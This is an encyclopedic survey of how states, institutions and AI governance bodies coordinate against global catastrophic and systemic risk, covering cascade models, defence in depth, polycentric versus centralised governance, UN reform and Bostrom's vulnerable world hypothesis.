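# Multi-agent governance of global systemic and catastrophic risk

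## Catastrophic risk in a world of many decision-makers

Multi-agent governance is the coordination of many separate decision-makers, none of whom controls the rest. Applied to global risk, it concerns how states, agencies, firms, communities and, increasingly, AI systems can keep their combined choices from ending in a worldwide disaster. A pandemic, a nuclear war or a collapse of the food trade could begin with decisions in one country and affect people everywhere, and no existing institution has the authority to prevent all of them. The subject draws on risk analysis, network science and political science. The main dispute is how much control anyone can or should have over the whole system.

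### What counts as a catastrophe

Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković define a global catastrophic risk as the possibility of serious damage to human well-being on a global scale. Their definition does not specify how much damage counts as serious, but *A safe governance space for humanity* (Fisher and Sandberg, 2022) adopts a threshold that Bostrom and Ćirković suggested: the event would probably harm tens of millions of people or cost trillions of US dollars.

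In *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a briefing for the United Nations disaster-risk office, Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) use a much higher threshold, the loss of at least 10 per cent of the world's population, which they admit is arbitrary. COVID-19 killed an estimated 6 to 20 million people, which exceeds Fisher and Sandberg's threshold but falls short of the 10 per cent one by a factor of about a hundred. The lower threshold has the practical advantage of including past events, against which researchers can check their claims. It is much less certain whether lessons from COVID-19 apply to an event a hundred times worse.

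An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. People disagree about which losses are as bad as extinction, so *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard et al., 2025) avoids the term and uses "extinction" and "societal collapse" instead.

Systemic risk is the risk that a failure in one part of a connected system spreads until the whole system fails. Helbing (2013), in *Globally networked risks and how to respond*, contrasts it with ordinary risk, where failures are statistically independent and an insurer can average over them. In a network, one local failure can cause others, and the possible damage grows with the size of the network. Helbing adds the term "hyper-risk" for networks that depend on other networks, as when electricity, food supply and finance all rely on one another. Much of the worry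 concerns global catastrophes that are also systemic, though a systemic failure can be as small as a regional blackout, and a global catastrophe can happen without spreading through a network.

### Networks that no one controls

Fisher and Sandberg treat most global risks as complex adaptive networks, whose parts respond to one another so that small changes can cascade and no single part controls the whole. They list five typical features, and a pandemic has all five.

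Connectivity comes from air routes and everyday social contact, which carry the pathogen. Self-organisation means the parts adjust to one another without a plan. The pathogen evolves, doctors learn, rumours circulate, and people change their habits in response. Control is distributed among individuals, governments and international organisations. The network is sensitive to small changes because an exponentially growing infection can die out or spread worldwide depending on whether one early attempt at containment works.

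Emergent order, the remaining feature, means that nobody can predict how the whole will behave from knowledge of the parts alone. Fisher and Sandberg give an example from COVID-19. Some authorities sounded too confident at first. When they turned out to be wrong, distrustful citizens became reluctant to wear masks or take vaccines. Infections rose, governments responded with stricter rules, and the rules led to street protests. The governments were part of the network they were trying to govern, and their own actions created new problems for them.

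Some other dangers fit less well. Fisher and Sandberg's comparison leaves several features blank for an asteroid strike, where the network appears mainly in the human response. A system can also be intricate without being complex in this sense. Arnscheidt and colleagues give the example of a jet engine, which is hard to understand, but an engineer who knows the parts and their fixed relations can still predict what it will do.

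### How a cascade grows

A simple calculation shows why small changes can matter so much. Suppose one component of a network fails. It has four neighbours, and it brings each of them down with probability q. On average the first failure then causes 4q more. Each of those causes another 4q, which makes (4q)² in the next round, and so on. The expected total, counting the first failure, is

1 + 4q + (4q)² + (4q)³ + … = 1/(1 − 4q),

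provided that 4q is less than one. Roch (2023), in *Branching processes*, a chapter of a probability textbook, derives the general formula for any number of neighbours.

| Chance of bringing down each neighbour (q) | Average failures caused by each failure | Expected total failures | Chance that the first failure causes no others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 5 | 41% |
| 0.24 | 0.96 | 25 | 33% |
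| 0.25 | 1.00 | no finite limit | 32% |

Raising q from 0.20 to 0.24 multiplies the expected damage by five, and at 0.25 the expected damage becomes infinite. Every cascade still ends at that value, as Roch shows, but a few grow so large that their average size is not finite. Above 0.25, some cascades never end. At q = 0.30, the chance that a single failure sets off an endless cascade works out to about 40 per cent. In a real, finite network, such a cascade would mean the loss of a large part of the network.

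The last column of the table shows that, in all three networks, between three and four failures in ten stop immediately. An operator who judges safety by experience and has seen only a few incidents could therefore easily mistake the network at 0.25 for the one at 0.20.

The formula rests on strong assumptions. Every failure must meet four neighbours that are still standing, which requires an endless network without loops. Failures must spread independently, q must be the same everywhere and throughout the cascade, and nobody may repair anything or step in. Loops and limited size make real cascades smaller than the formula predicts, while variation in q makes them larger on average. If q is 0.16 on half of all days and 0.24 on the other half, the average cascade has nearly 14 failures, compared with the 5 that the formula gives for the average q of 0.20.

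Helbing's own simulation lets conditions change as the infection spreads. It has 2,500 nodes in a grid, most with four neighbours and a few with an extra link to a distant node. At each step, an infected node infects each healthy neighbour with probability 0.08 and recovers with probability 0.4, but recovery costs money that only healthy nodes generate. While the money lasts, a node stays infected for about two and a half steps and infects at most 0.8 of its four neighbours on average, which is below the threshold for sustained spread. Once the budget runs out, recovery stops and the infection spreads explosively. Helbing concludes that responders should concentrate on stopping a cascade at the start, when the damage may not yet look like a problem.

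Engineers already use this kind of mathematics on power grids. *Using Transmission Line Outage Data to Estimate Cascading Failure Propagation* (Ren and Dobson, 2008) estimates how strongly outages spread from nine years of records on a grid of about 200 lines. *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages With Multi-Type Branching Processes* (Qi, Ju and Sun, 2014) uses simulated blackouts and counts failed lines, lost power supply and isolated parts of the grid together. The system turned out to be closer to the threshold than it looked when each was counted separately. That result agrees with Helbing's concern about networks that depend on other networks, though it comes from one simulated grid, and the method leaves out the physics of how outages spread. There is no comparable series of collapses of the world's food or financial system as a whole from which to estimate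 q. The calculation is best taken as an explanation of why thresholds are dangerous, not as a forecast of when the world will reach one.

### Sensible choices, shared danger

Unlike the components in these models, those in the real cases often make choices. An agent is anything that makes decisions and acts on them, such as a person, a firm, a state, an agency or an AI system. An AI agent is software that pursues tasks independently on someone's behalf, using tools and dealing with other systems. A governance architecture is the arrangement of institutions, rules and technical systems that coordinates the decisions of many agents. For pandemics, it includes the World Health Organization, national health ministries, the rules on reporting outbreaks and the databases that laboratories share.

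Agents who all want to survive can still create a danger to everyone, and one explanation is that a few of them are responsible. Arnscheidt and colleagues report that 78 fossil-fuel producers account for more than 70 per cent of cumulative carbon dioxide emissions, that nine states hold nuclear weapons, and that a handful of companies lead the race in AI. If responsibility is that concentrated, regulators can start with a small number of actors.

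Arnscheidt and colleagues think this answer is correct but incomplete, because these actors work within systems where creating the risk makes sense for them, or appears to. An oil company that stops drilling gives up its profit while its competitors carry on. A state that gives up its weapons bears the whole danger of being without them. In each case, an agent that continues gets most of the benefit while the rest of the world shares the harm, which game theorists call the tragedy of the commons. Arnscheidt and colleagues also caution that stories about rational self-interest describe behaviour imperfectly and can encourage the conduct they describe.

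Agents can also weaken the system without creating any obvious hazard. Farmers and food companies have come to rely on a few staple grains because these yield more, so a disease in one of them would now hurt far more people. Close trade links let one region cover another's bad harvest, but they also spread large shocks. Arnscheidt and colleagues borrow a thought experiment about a hundred ladders leaning against a wall. If the ladders are tied together, each one is much less likely to fall, but if any fall, they all do. In markets, agents profit from the efficiency every year and are seldom charged for the fragility.

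Arnscheidt and colleagues organise this into a four-part framework. Hazards are the events that could start a catastrophe. Vulnerability is the property of a system that determines how bad the result will be, and amplification is the process by which the damage outgrows its cause. Latent risk stays dormant until conditions change. Their example is a scheme to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. It might work well for decades, but if a war interrupted the spraying, temperatures would rise very quickly. Human activity creates most of the hazards they consider grave and nearly all of the vulnerability.

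Good conduct by each agent is therefore not enough to prevent catastrophe. Helbing cites the British Academy's explanation of why nobody foresaw the 2008 financial crisis: people seemed to be doing their own jobs properly, and often well by the usual measures, but the separate risks added up to a vast one. Banks had spread their risks to be safer, but in a dense enough network, spreading risk can also spread failure from bank to bank. Similarly, when a crowd exceeds a certain density, small accidental pushes add up from body to body until people fall, and policing individual behaviour does little to help.

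Helbing's remedy is to change the rules of interaction and let agents organise themselves within them. His example is traffic lights. A control centre cannot calculate the best timing for a whole city fast enough, so it uses a schedule for typical traffic. Lights that respond to approaching cars and coordinate with the next junction make journeys shorter and more predictable. The example is persuasive as engineering, but a city owns all its traffic lights and can install the new rules itself. States and firms would have to agree to new rules, and some of them gain from the present ones.

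### Three layers of defence

Dividing the path to disaster into stages makes it easier to decide what a governance architecture should do. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) distinguishes three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience keeps a global catastrophe from ending in extinction.

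A risk causes extinction only if it gets through every layer of defence, so the probability of extinction is a product, p = c × g × e. Here c is the chance that a catastrophe occurs, g the chance that it then becomes global, and e the chance that a global catastrophe then leads to extinction. With invented values of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.01, the product is 0.0002, or one in 5,000. Cutting g by 0.05 halves the product, while cutting c by the same amount reduces it by only a quarter. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to ask which of the three probabilities they can halve the most times with their money. With a large budget, it is usually best to spend on all three, since the cheap improvements in any one layer soon run out.

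The best mix depends on the danger. After a large asteroid hits, g is close to one and a faster response would help little, so the money should go to detecting asteroids and securing food. An epidemic starts small and grows in many steps, so responders get repeated chances to contain it, and the early chances are worth the most. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also warn that a cascade can disable the response to it. For example, they advise against keeping the plan for a power cut on a computer.

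The product makes the layers look more separate than they are. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that travel bans in a pandemic may slow the spread but also delay research on a treatment. A regional war that poses no direct risk of extinction can wreck the cooperation that every layer depends on. Even a country's resilience depends on other countries. *No Place to Hide?*, a review of which places would best withstand various catastrophes, found none that was resilient to all of them. Australia did well in the widest range of scenarios, but it would still need continued trade and international cooperation.

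### Five proposals for coordination

Researchers have proposed five main ways of coordinating the agents on whom these defences depend. Polycentric governance builds on existing institutions and leaves authority with several partly independent centres whose remits overlap. A central authority would be a single body able to set and enforce rules for all the agents that matter to a risk. Under adaptive governance, institutions would continuously monitor the network and revise their policies as it changes. Fisher and Sandberg set out five necessary conditions for this approach. Shared world models are linked causal models that people, institutions and machines would all use and update, so that each could predict how its actions would affect the others. The newest proposal would use common rules and markets to keep the combined behaviour of large populations of AI agents safe, even when some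 of the agents are badly designed or badly used.

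## Many overlapping institutions, and the case for building on them

Governments have built separate institutions to deal with different global dangers and have left some dangers almost unaddressed. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) surveys the governance of eight hazards and two underlying drivers, inequality and ecological collapse. Rhodes and Kemp wrote the survey for the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation that campaigns for better global governance. They wrote it in 2019, so its entry on AI is out of date.

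| Danger | Main institutions in 2019 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Non-Proliferation Treaty, International Atomic Energy Agency, test-ban monitoring | Arsenals still large enough for a nuclear winter; very little planning for the aftermath |
| Chemical weapons | Chemical Weapons Convention, with its own inspectors | Unclear rules on chemicals for law enforcement |
| Biological weapons | Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention | No verification |
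| Pandemics | World Health Organization, International Health Regulations | Most countries lack basic capacity to respond |
| Climate change | UN Framework Convention, Paris Agreement | Weak compliance; no procedure for tipping points |
| Solar geoengineering | A non-binding decision under the Convention on Biological Diversity | Almost no binding rules |
| Asteroid impact | UN space committee, warning network, mission-planning group | Little preparation for an actual impact |
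| Super-volcanic eruption | Networks of scientists and observatories | No global body in charge |
| Catastrophic uses of AI | Voluntary principles, company self-regulation | No effective international law |

Rhodes and Kemp conclude that international law covers several of the gravest hazards but usually works badly. The institutions can seldom enforce their rules, and each state still has an incentive to leave the effort to others. No central body coordinates responses across the hazards or watches for new ones.

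A treaty's wording is a poor guide to how much protection it gives. The chemical and biological weapons conventions both build on the Geneva Protocol of 1925, and each bans a whole class of weapons. An organisation with about 500 staff and some €70 million a year carries out inspections under the chemical convention. The biological convention has three staff, and it has no inspections because talks on a verification system failed in the early 2000s. Biology is also harder to police, because much of the equipment for peaceful research could be used in a weapons programme.

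Most of the institutions work on prevention, the first of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' three layers of defence. Space agencies track asteroids, study how to deflect them and report to a UN committee with 92 member states. Volcanoes have only expert networks, such as one that links 80 observatories in 33 countries. Yet Rhodes and Kemp expect a super-eruption about once in 17,000 years, and a globally catastrophic asteroid strike only once in several hundred thousand. Volcanoes have weaker institutions partly because nobody knows how to prevent an eruption. That makes preparation more important, and much of it would also help after an asteroid strike or a nuclear war, since all three could cool the planet and ruin harvests. The UN's disaster-risk office concentrates on ordinary natural disasters, so no institution plans for the aftermath of any of the three on the necessary scale.

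Climate change is among the most heavily governed hazards, but the results are still poor. Projections available in 2019 put median warming by 2100 between 2.6 and 3.5 °C. The Paris Agreement does not mention fossil fuels. Negotiators also planned for the likely amount of warming and neglected extreme cases, so the main agreements contain no procedure for a rapid response if part of the climate system nears a tipping point. The clearest success in the survey is the protection of the ozone layer, where Rhodes and Kemp judge the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol effective.

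The foundation's newer report, *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, gives little sign that the gaps have closed. Its conclusion, *A system under stress*, by Mineur, Möller-Loswick and Olin-Pape, compares asteroids with the possible collapse of the Atlantic currents that carry warm water north. States coordinate a response once an asteroid's chance of hitting the Earth passes 1 per cent, but they have no comparable arrangement for the currents, where Mineur and colleagues consider the risk far higher. They also find that political deadlock, weak enforcement and chronic underfunding restrict existing bodies, including the Security Council and the International Criminal Court.

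The same foundation published both documents, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Still, many of the gaps can be verified, for example by checking whether a treaty provides for inspections.

### AI in late 2026

AI now has more international institutions than it did in 2019, but hardly any can compel anyone. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two by resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who are to produce an annual "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary of the evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum where governments and others discuss that evidence and compare policies, and the resolution set its first session for Geneva in July 2026. The panel cannot demand data from companies, and the dialogue cannot bind states. Both also cover only non-military AI, which leaves out autonomous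 weapons and cyberwarfare, two of the three catastrophic uses that worried Rhodes and Kemp.

Unlike the other two, the Security Council can impose legal obligations on every member state under Chapter VII of the UN Charter and back them with sanctions. It did something close to legislating in 2004, when resolution 1540 required all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups. A meeting such as the one it held on AI in September 2026 creates no obligations by itself. The Council would have to pass a resolution, which requires nine of fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, both have a veto.

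In the United States, the main new arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines are more concrete than anything the UN bodies have produced. But a company can abandon a voluntary commitment without breaking the law, and no Chinese developer is among the six.

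At the regional level, the European Union's AI Act is binding law, but it applies only within the European market. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) describes how the Act sorts AI systems by risk and imposes duties much like those in product safety law.

### The case for many centres

In 1961 the political economists Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren argued against merging overlapping institutions, which reformers often want to do with a patchwork like this one. They were writing about a much smaller setting, the American metropolitan area, where many local governments had overlapping responsibilities and consolidation was in fashion. They thought residents could do well under a "polycentric political system", in which any group with a shared problem could use an existing authority or create a new one. Researchers at Indiana University later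 tested the idea on police services and found that leaving departments unmerged had at least some benefits.

Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, extended the argument from cities to fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. Economists had expected a tragedy of the commons unless a government took charge or divided the resource into private plots. She and her colleagues documented many groups that avoided it without either remedy. Users agreed on limits, watched one another, punished those who took too much and met to revise the rules. *Costs and Challenges of Polycentric Governance* (McGinnis, 2011) reports that some of these arrangements have survived for centuries with minimal help from officials. McGinnis wants governments to presume that a group can manage its own commons, and to intervene only when the group demonstrably fails.

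The Ostroms and their successors claim mostly practical advantages for overlapping institutions. Local people know things a distant ministry does not, such as which canal silts up first, and they are more likely to obey rules they helped write. Separate institutions can try different policies at once and copy whatever works. McGinnis compares this variety to biodiversity, since it preserves options for unforeseen conditions. If one institution fails, others remain in place.

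McGinnis also explains more exactly how having many centres protects weak groups. Let S be the lowest cost of setting up a new institution, and suppose that every group able to gain more than S by acting together has already organised. Then nobody can impose a cost greater than S on another group for long, because the victims would find it worthwhile to resist. In an invented example, a mine's waste costs three downstream villages 30 each, or 90 in all. The villages will create a joint river authority and fight the mine if the authority costs 50 to set up, but they will put up with the damage if it costs 120. McGinnis therefore sees the main task of officials as keeping S low for groups of every kind, without doing the organising for them.

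### From fisheries to the planet

In 2010 Elinor Ostrom applied the approach to global environmental change. She argued that cities, firms and countries could begin cutting emissions at many scales, and learn from one another's results, without waiting for a perfect treaty.

Many local governments have begun working on sustainability. ICLEI, a network of them, had more than 1,750 members when Rhodes and Kemp wrote. Learning among them is less organised than the theory requires. The UN climate secretariat keeps a database of pledges by cities and companies, but it has no mandate to compare or criticise them, so a city that wants to know which policies worked has to find out for itself.

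Global risks differ from fisheries in ways that weaken the argument. Fishers on one bay can see who is cheating and will soon meet them again, whereas the UN's 193 member states have very unequal interests and can hide much of what they do. McGinnis's model also fits global risks poorly. The losses from a global catastrophe would far exceed the cost of almost any institution, so the model would predict that the potential victims had organised long ago. They have not, because many of them have not been born and those alive can each hope that others will pay. Organising to resist after the damage is done would be too late.

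Of the advantages of having many institutions, experimentation is the hardest to carry over to catastrophic risk. A village that sets its fishing limit too high has a bad season and lowers it, and its neighbours learn from the mistake. Such trial and error also works for carbon taxes, vaccination campaigns and the early containment of an outbreak, where errors are survivable. Nobody can learn this way how to avoid a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. The difficulty is greatest when a single actor can cause the disaster, a possibility central to Nick Bostrom's case against the present international order.

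Elinor Ostrom concluded that local self-government was likely to last only inside a wider system with other ways of making decisions and settling disputes at several levels. Irrigators who disagree over water can go to a regional council or a court. States have international courts, but usually no court that can both hear a case without their consent and enforce its judgment. Her defenders can answer that the wider system need not be a superior authority, and that in some game-theory models local sanctions sustain cooperation better than a single global one. This answer is reasonable for problems on which most states want roughly the same outcome, but weaker where a great power sees an advantage in the dangerous activity.

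Several institutions are safer than one only if they do not all fail for the same reason. Rhodes and Kemp worry about what would happen to asteroid monitoring, one of the better parts of the patchwork, if a major partner withdrew. Many UN bodies rely on the same few large donors, so one government's change of policy could weaken a dozen of them in the same year.

### One body for AI, or many?

AI is a useful test case because the institutions that govern it are still forming. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) looked to the history of trade, environmental and other treaties for guidance. They use "centralisation" to mean putting the governance of an issue under a single umbrella body. They treat it as a matter of degree, with trade, under the World Trade Organization (WTO), near the centralised end and the environment near the other.

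The strongest argument for a central body is that it can settle conflicts between rules. From 1987 even the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty that is the survey's success story, encouraged manufacturers to replace ozone-depleting chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases. No one had the authority to reconcile ozone policy with climate policy, and governments took almost three decades to agree on an amendment. The WTO's rules, by contrast, are so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with them. Cihon and colleagues count this as evidence of the WTO's power, but it also shows that a strong institution for one goal can crowd out another.

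A single body would also take fewer resources to participate in. Hundreds of overlapping environmental agreements mean hundreds of meetings and reports, and small states, unlike large ones, often lack the resources to keep up. In AI, every organisation that wants to regulate competently has to hire from the same small pool of experts.

However, central bodies take a long time to create. Negotiating the Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years, and another eight passed before it entered into force. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26 per cent. The Uruguay Round, which began in 1986 and eventually included 125 parties, took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38 per cent. It also covered services and intellectual property, so the number of parties explains only part of the delay. In AI, 91 months is a very long time, and companies and states would meanwhile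 establish the practices that the rules were meant to govern.

A central body may be brittle once it exists. It gives lobbyists a single target, and Cihon and colleagues cite undue corporate influence at the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic. The historical record does not clearly favor either arrangement on this point, because in a patchwork of institutions powerful actors can send delegates to every forum and weaker ones cannot. A danger more specific to centralization is that a failing institution may survive and block better ones. Cihon and colleagues think good design can reduce the risk, for example through periodic renegotiation or clauses that make rules expire unless members renew them.

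Strict rules and wide membership are also hard to combine. The negotiators of the Paris Agreement kept its legal obligations light so that an American president could join without the Senate's approval. The United States has since left the agreement twice. A fragmented system partly avoids this problem by letting a reluctant power sign only the parts it can accept, though the parts it refuses may be the ones that matter most. In military AI, for instance, states could agree separately on testing standards for autonomous weapons and on liability for what the weapons do.

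Fragmentation also allows forum shopping, in which actors take an issue to whichever body suits them. Most of the actors that have done this successfully were powerful, usually the United States. Rich countries, for example, moved intellectual property out of a UN trade forum that was sympathetic to developing states, first to a specialist agency and later to the WTO. But campaigners against landmines also succeeded with this tactic. When talks in the established forum stalled, they and supportive governments negotiated the Ottawa Treaty outside it.

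The remaining hope is that a patchwork of institutions will organise itself. This happened in international trade, where a general tariff agreement and many regional and sectoral treaties came together in the WTO. It took decades, and for many of those years states chose whichever forum suited them or did nothing.

Cihon and colleagues neither endorse nor reject a central body. They think a well-designed one with a coherent remit could be an improvement, but a bad one could prove "a fate worse than fragmentation". They add that the real obstacle may be geopolitical, in which case a new structure would only add another place for the same disputes. Meanwhile, they recommend watching whether AI institutions contradict one another, coordinate and fill gaps. As of late 2026 there is some coordination, since the UN's scientific panel reports to its dialogue. The record on filling gaps is worse.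 In 2020, Cihon and colleagues named cyberwarfare and autonomous weapons as growing failures, and the new UN bodies have no mandate for either.

### What it costs to keep many centres

McGinnis complains that political scientists in the Ostroms' tradition have tended to treat the attractions of polycentric governance as self-evident and have paid little attention to the work it requires, such as attending meetings and enforcing rules. In his model, lowering S lets more groups organise, but each new institution adds to the total work of governing. The number of possible groups rises very quickly with the number of participants. Ten states could form 1,013 different groups of two or more, and the 193 members of the UN about 10⁵⁸. Long before a system had that many institutions, people would be spending more time on governing than on anything else, and citizens would no longer understand who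 was responsible for what.

Because the system is hard to run, its participants keep trying to simplify it. McGinnis imagines a senior official who has to settle a dispute between two regions, each relying on its own law. A single law for both would make the job much easier. Companies that trade across the border would also want a single law, and so might activists who object to low wages or pollution on the other side. Local officials would resist, perhaps out of loyalty to local custom and perhaps because they wrote the local rules to benefit themselves. Enough reasonable requests for uniformity would destroy the variety that made the system adaptable, even though no one intends to.

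For catastrophic risk, some of that uniformity is desirable. If laboratory safety standards vary, the most careless laboratory can endanger the whole world. Diversity is more useful in treating an infection, where trying many methods will probably find a good one sooner than relying on a single method. McGinnis is thinking mainly of regional and national governance, where a bad rule mostly hurts the people who live under it. When the harm can spread further, the diversity he prefers needs to be combined with a minimum standard.

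McGinnis describes other ways the balance can fail. Local strongmen may gain control of armed force and divide the territory, or a central government may take over every means of organising. Experts may rule without regard for what the public wants. Frightened communities may cut themselves off from their neighbours. His historical example is the Holy Roman Empire, where Church, merchants, cities and nobles lived under overlapping legal orders. It was slow to develop and adopt new technology, and it fell to the armies and administrations of centralised states. Supporters of a central authority could cite this case as evidence that a polycentric order may be pleasant to live in and still lose to its rivals. McGinnis replies that the most centralised states of the twentieth century, the totalitarian ones, lost in turn to more open societies.

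McGinnis generally argues that governments should not try to minimise cost. A system that is cheap to run has usually saved money by giving up local knowledge, spare capacity and the freedom to experiment, all of which it needs when conditions change. This is a good argument for accepting some cost, but it does not establish how much, and McGinnis offers no way of measuring S or the benefits.

The evidence so far is inconclusive. *Empirical research on polycentric governance* (Baldwin et al., 2023), a systematic review, found both good and bad outcomes, which the structure alone does little to explain. New York City and Flint, Michigan, both supply water under the US division of authority between federal, state and local government, yet New York became an international model of collaborative management while officials in Flint let the supply become contaminated with lead. Baldwin et al. therefore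 call for long-term research on how context, daily operation and feedback from results lead to such different outcomes.

The Ostrom Workshop's *Understanding undesirable trajectories of collective action* suggests that "system stewards" might notice when a polycentric system is going wrong and mobilise forces to correct it. It also warns that powerful actors can hide their intentions behind administrative complexity. A city or country may have people able to act as stewards, while the obvious candidate for the world as a whole is the United Nations.

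### Repairing the United Nations

In *Global Governance and Peace in Times of Catastrophic Risks*, the Brazilian policy researcher Adriana Abdenur (2022) argues for strengthening the UN. She considers it the most universal and legitimate forum for negotiating global norms because nearly every country is a member and it also works with civil society, companies and local governments. But writing shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, she described a crisis of multilateralism without precedent since the Second World War, and called for rethinking global governance in order to save it.

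Abdenur's remedies build on what the UN already does: mediation, conflict prevention, disarmament, and humanitarian work that reaches war zones through local partners. She would add newer practices, such as peacebuilding that takes account of climate change. She bases her case on the UN's reach and legitimacy, and does not compare it with a purpose-built alternative. Her case still has force, because a new body would have to persuade some 190 governments to join and would face the same divided powers that paralyse the UN.

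Others want a coordinator within the existing system. Under a proposal from T20 Brasil, the group of think tanks that advised the G20 during Brazil's presidency, the G20 would recognise global catastrophic risk as a priority and use its position to bring together bodies such as the G7, the OECD and the World Health Organization. This would be quick because it needs no treaty, but it would exclude most of the world's governments, and G20 declarations are not binding.

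Lopez-Claros and Miller (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, a review of the foundation's report of the same name, go further. They accept that no single institution can handle every risk, but they want a conference under Article 109 to revise the UN Charter so that the UN becomes capable of binding cooperation. They are advocates, writing for the Global Governance Forum, a group that promotes this reform with the foundation's support. Two-thirds of the General Assembly and any nine members of the Security Council can convene such a conference, and no state can veto that decision. However, the conference's amendments take effect only after two-thirds of all member states have ratified them, including all five permanent members of the Council.

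## A central authority with the power to prevent

All of these reforms would leave the most powerful states free to refuse. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom argues that as technology advances, civilisation could in some circumstances survive only with far stronger policing, far stronger global governance, or both.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it. Bostrom thinks it is luck that no one has drawn a black ball so far.

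Nick Bostrom's main illustration in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" is a history in which nuclear weapons turned out to be easy to make. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In Bostrom's scenario, anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A government could ban nuclear physics, but students would wonder why, and some would work it out. It could also confiscate glass and batteries, but it would never get all of them. Sooner or later someone would destroy a city, and others would follow. When the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, nobody yet knew that bombs would be hard to build.

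Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. He sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know when the harm would be bad enough to justify drastic changes in government.

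The term "semi-anarchic default condition" describes three features of the present world order. First, states cannot watch people closely enough to prevent practically every serious crime. Second, no mechanism reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. Third, people and governments have varied motives. Many pursue money, power or comfort, while a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

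Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability, which call for different remedies.

| Type | How devastation comes about | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people cause it | Home-made nuclear bombs | Preventive policing everywhere, plus global governance if some states refuse to police |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong reasons to use a devastating capability | A nuclear first strike that the victim cannot answer | Global governance |
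| 2b | Very many people each gain by doing slight damage | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Global governance, usually with ordinary regulation inside each country |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger and destroys by accident | A physics experiment that turns the Earth into "strange matter" | More caution, provided that less careful actors do not follow |

In the first-strike example, war could break out even if neither side wanted it. During the Cold War, missile submarines were so hard to find that neither superpower could expect to destroy the other's weapons in a single strike. If submarines had been easy to track, each side would have had reason to fear that waiting would let the other strike first. Bostrom puts a race to build superintelligent AI in the same class, since the leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing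 the lead to someone more reckless.

Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test in 1954, is a milder precedent for accidents of the hidden kind. Scientists expected it to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. In 1942, Manhattan Project scientists had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they correctly calculated that it would not.

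### From vulnerability to policing and global governance

Bostrom first considers milder remedies. Stopping all technological development would itself be a catastrophe. He favours having researchers delay particular dangers and speed up protective inventions, but this fails where destruction keeps its advantage over defence. Secrecy only delays the danger, because other people will rediscover what one group conceals.

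Changing people's motives would help less than one might expect. If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, the residual is about 8,000 people worldwide. Nobody knows how many of them it would take to devastate civilisation with some future technology. One might be enough with an engineered pandemic, but it might take hundreds if each person can destroy only one city. If the number needed lies between 1 and 10,000, with each tenfold step equally likely, the chance that N people are enough is log₁₀(N)/4, which is 98 per cent for 8,000 people and still 90 per cent for 4,000. Bostrom similarly estimates, roughly, that halving the residual might cut this kind of risk by 5 or 10 per cent.

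The remaining options are policing and governance. Bostrom illustrates sufficiently reliable policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software interprets the feed in real time, and an officer investigates anything suspicious. He calculates that if the system cost $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of global GDP. But a state that watches its own citizens perfectly can still start a war or refuse to cut emissions, so dangers that arise from states' incentives require an institution that can overrule states. An easily made pathogen capable of killing billions would require both policing and such an institution, because a single country that declined to police it would endanger everyone.

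Bostrom concludes that the vulnerable world hypothesis gives a pro tanto reason for stronger policing and global governance, meaning a reason that others may outweigh. Readers have often taken his argument as a recommendation to build a global police state, which goes beyond this conclusion. The strength of the reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He accepts that such powers could entrench despots or end political progress, and he does not weigh those dangers against the benefits. In practice he would start with partial measures, such as background checks in some laboratories and better tracking of biological equipment.

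### A treaty to stop superintelligence

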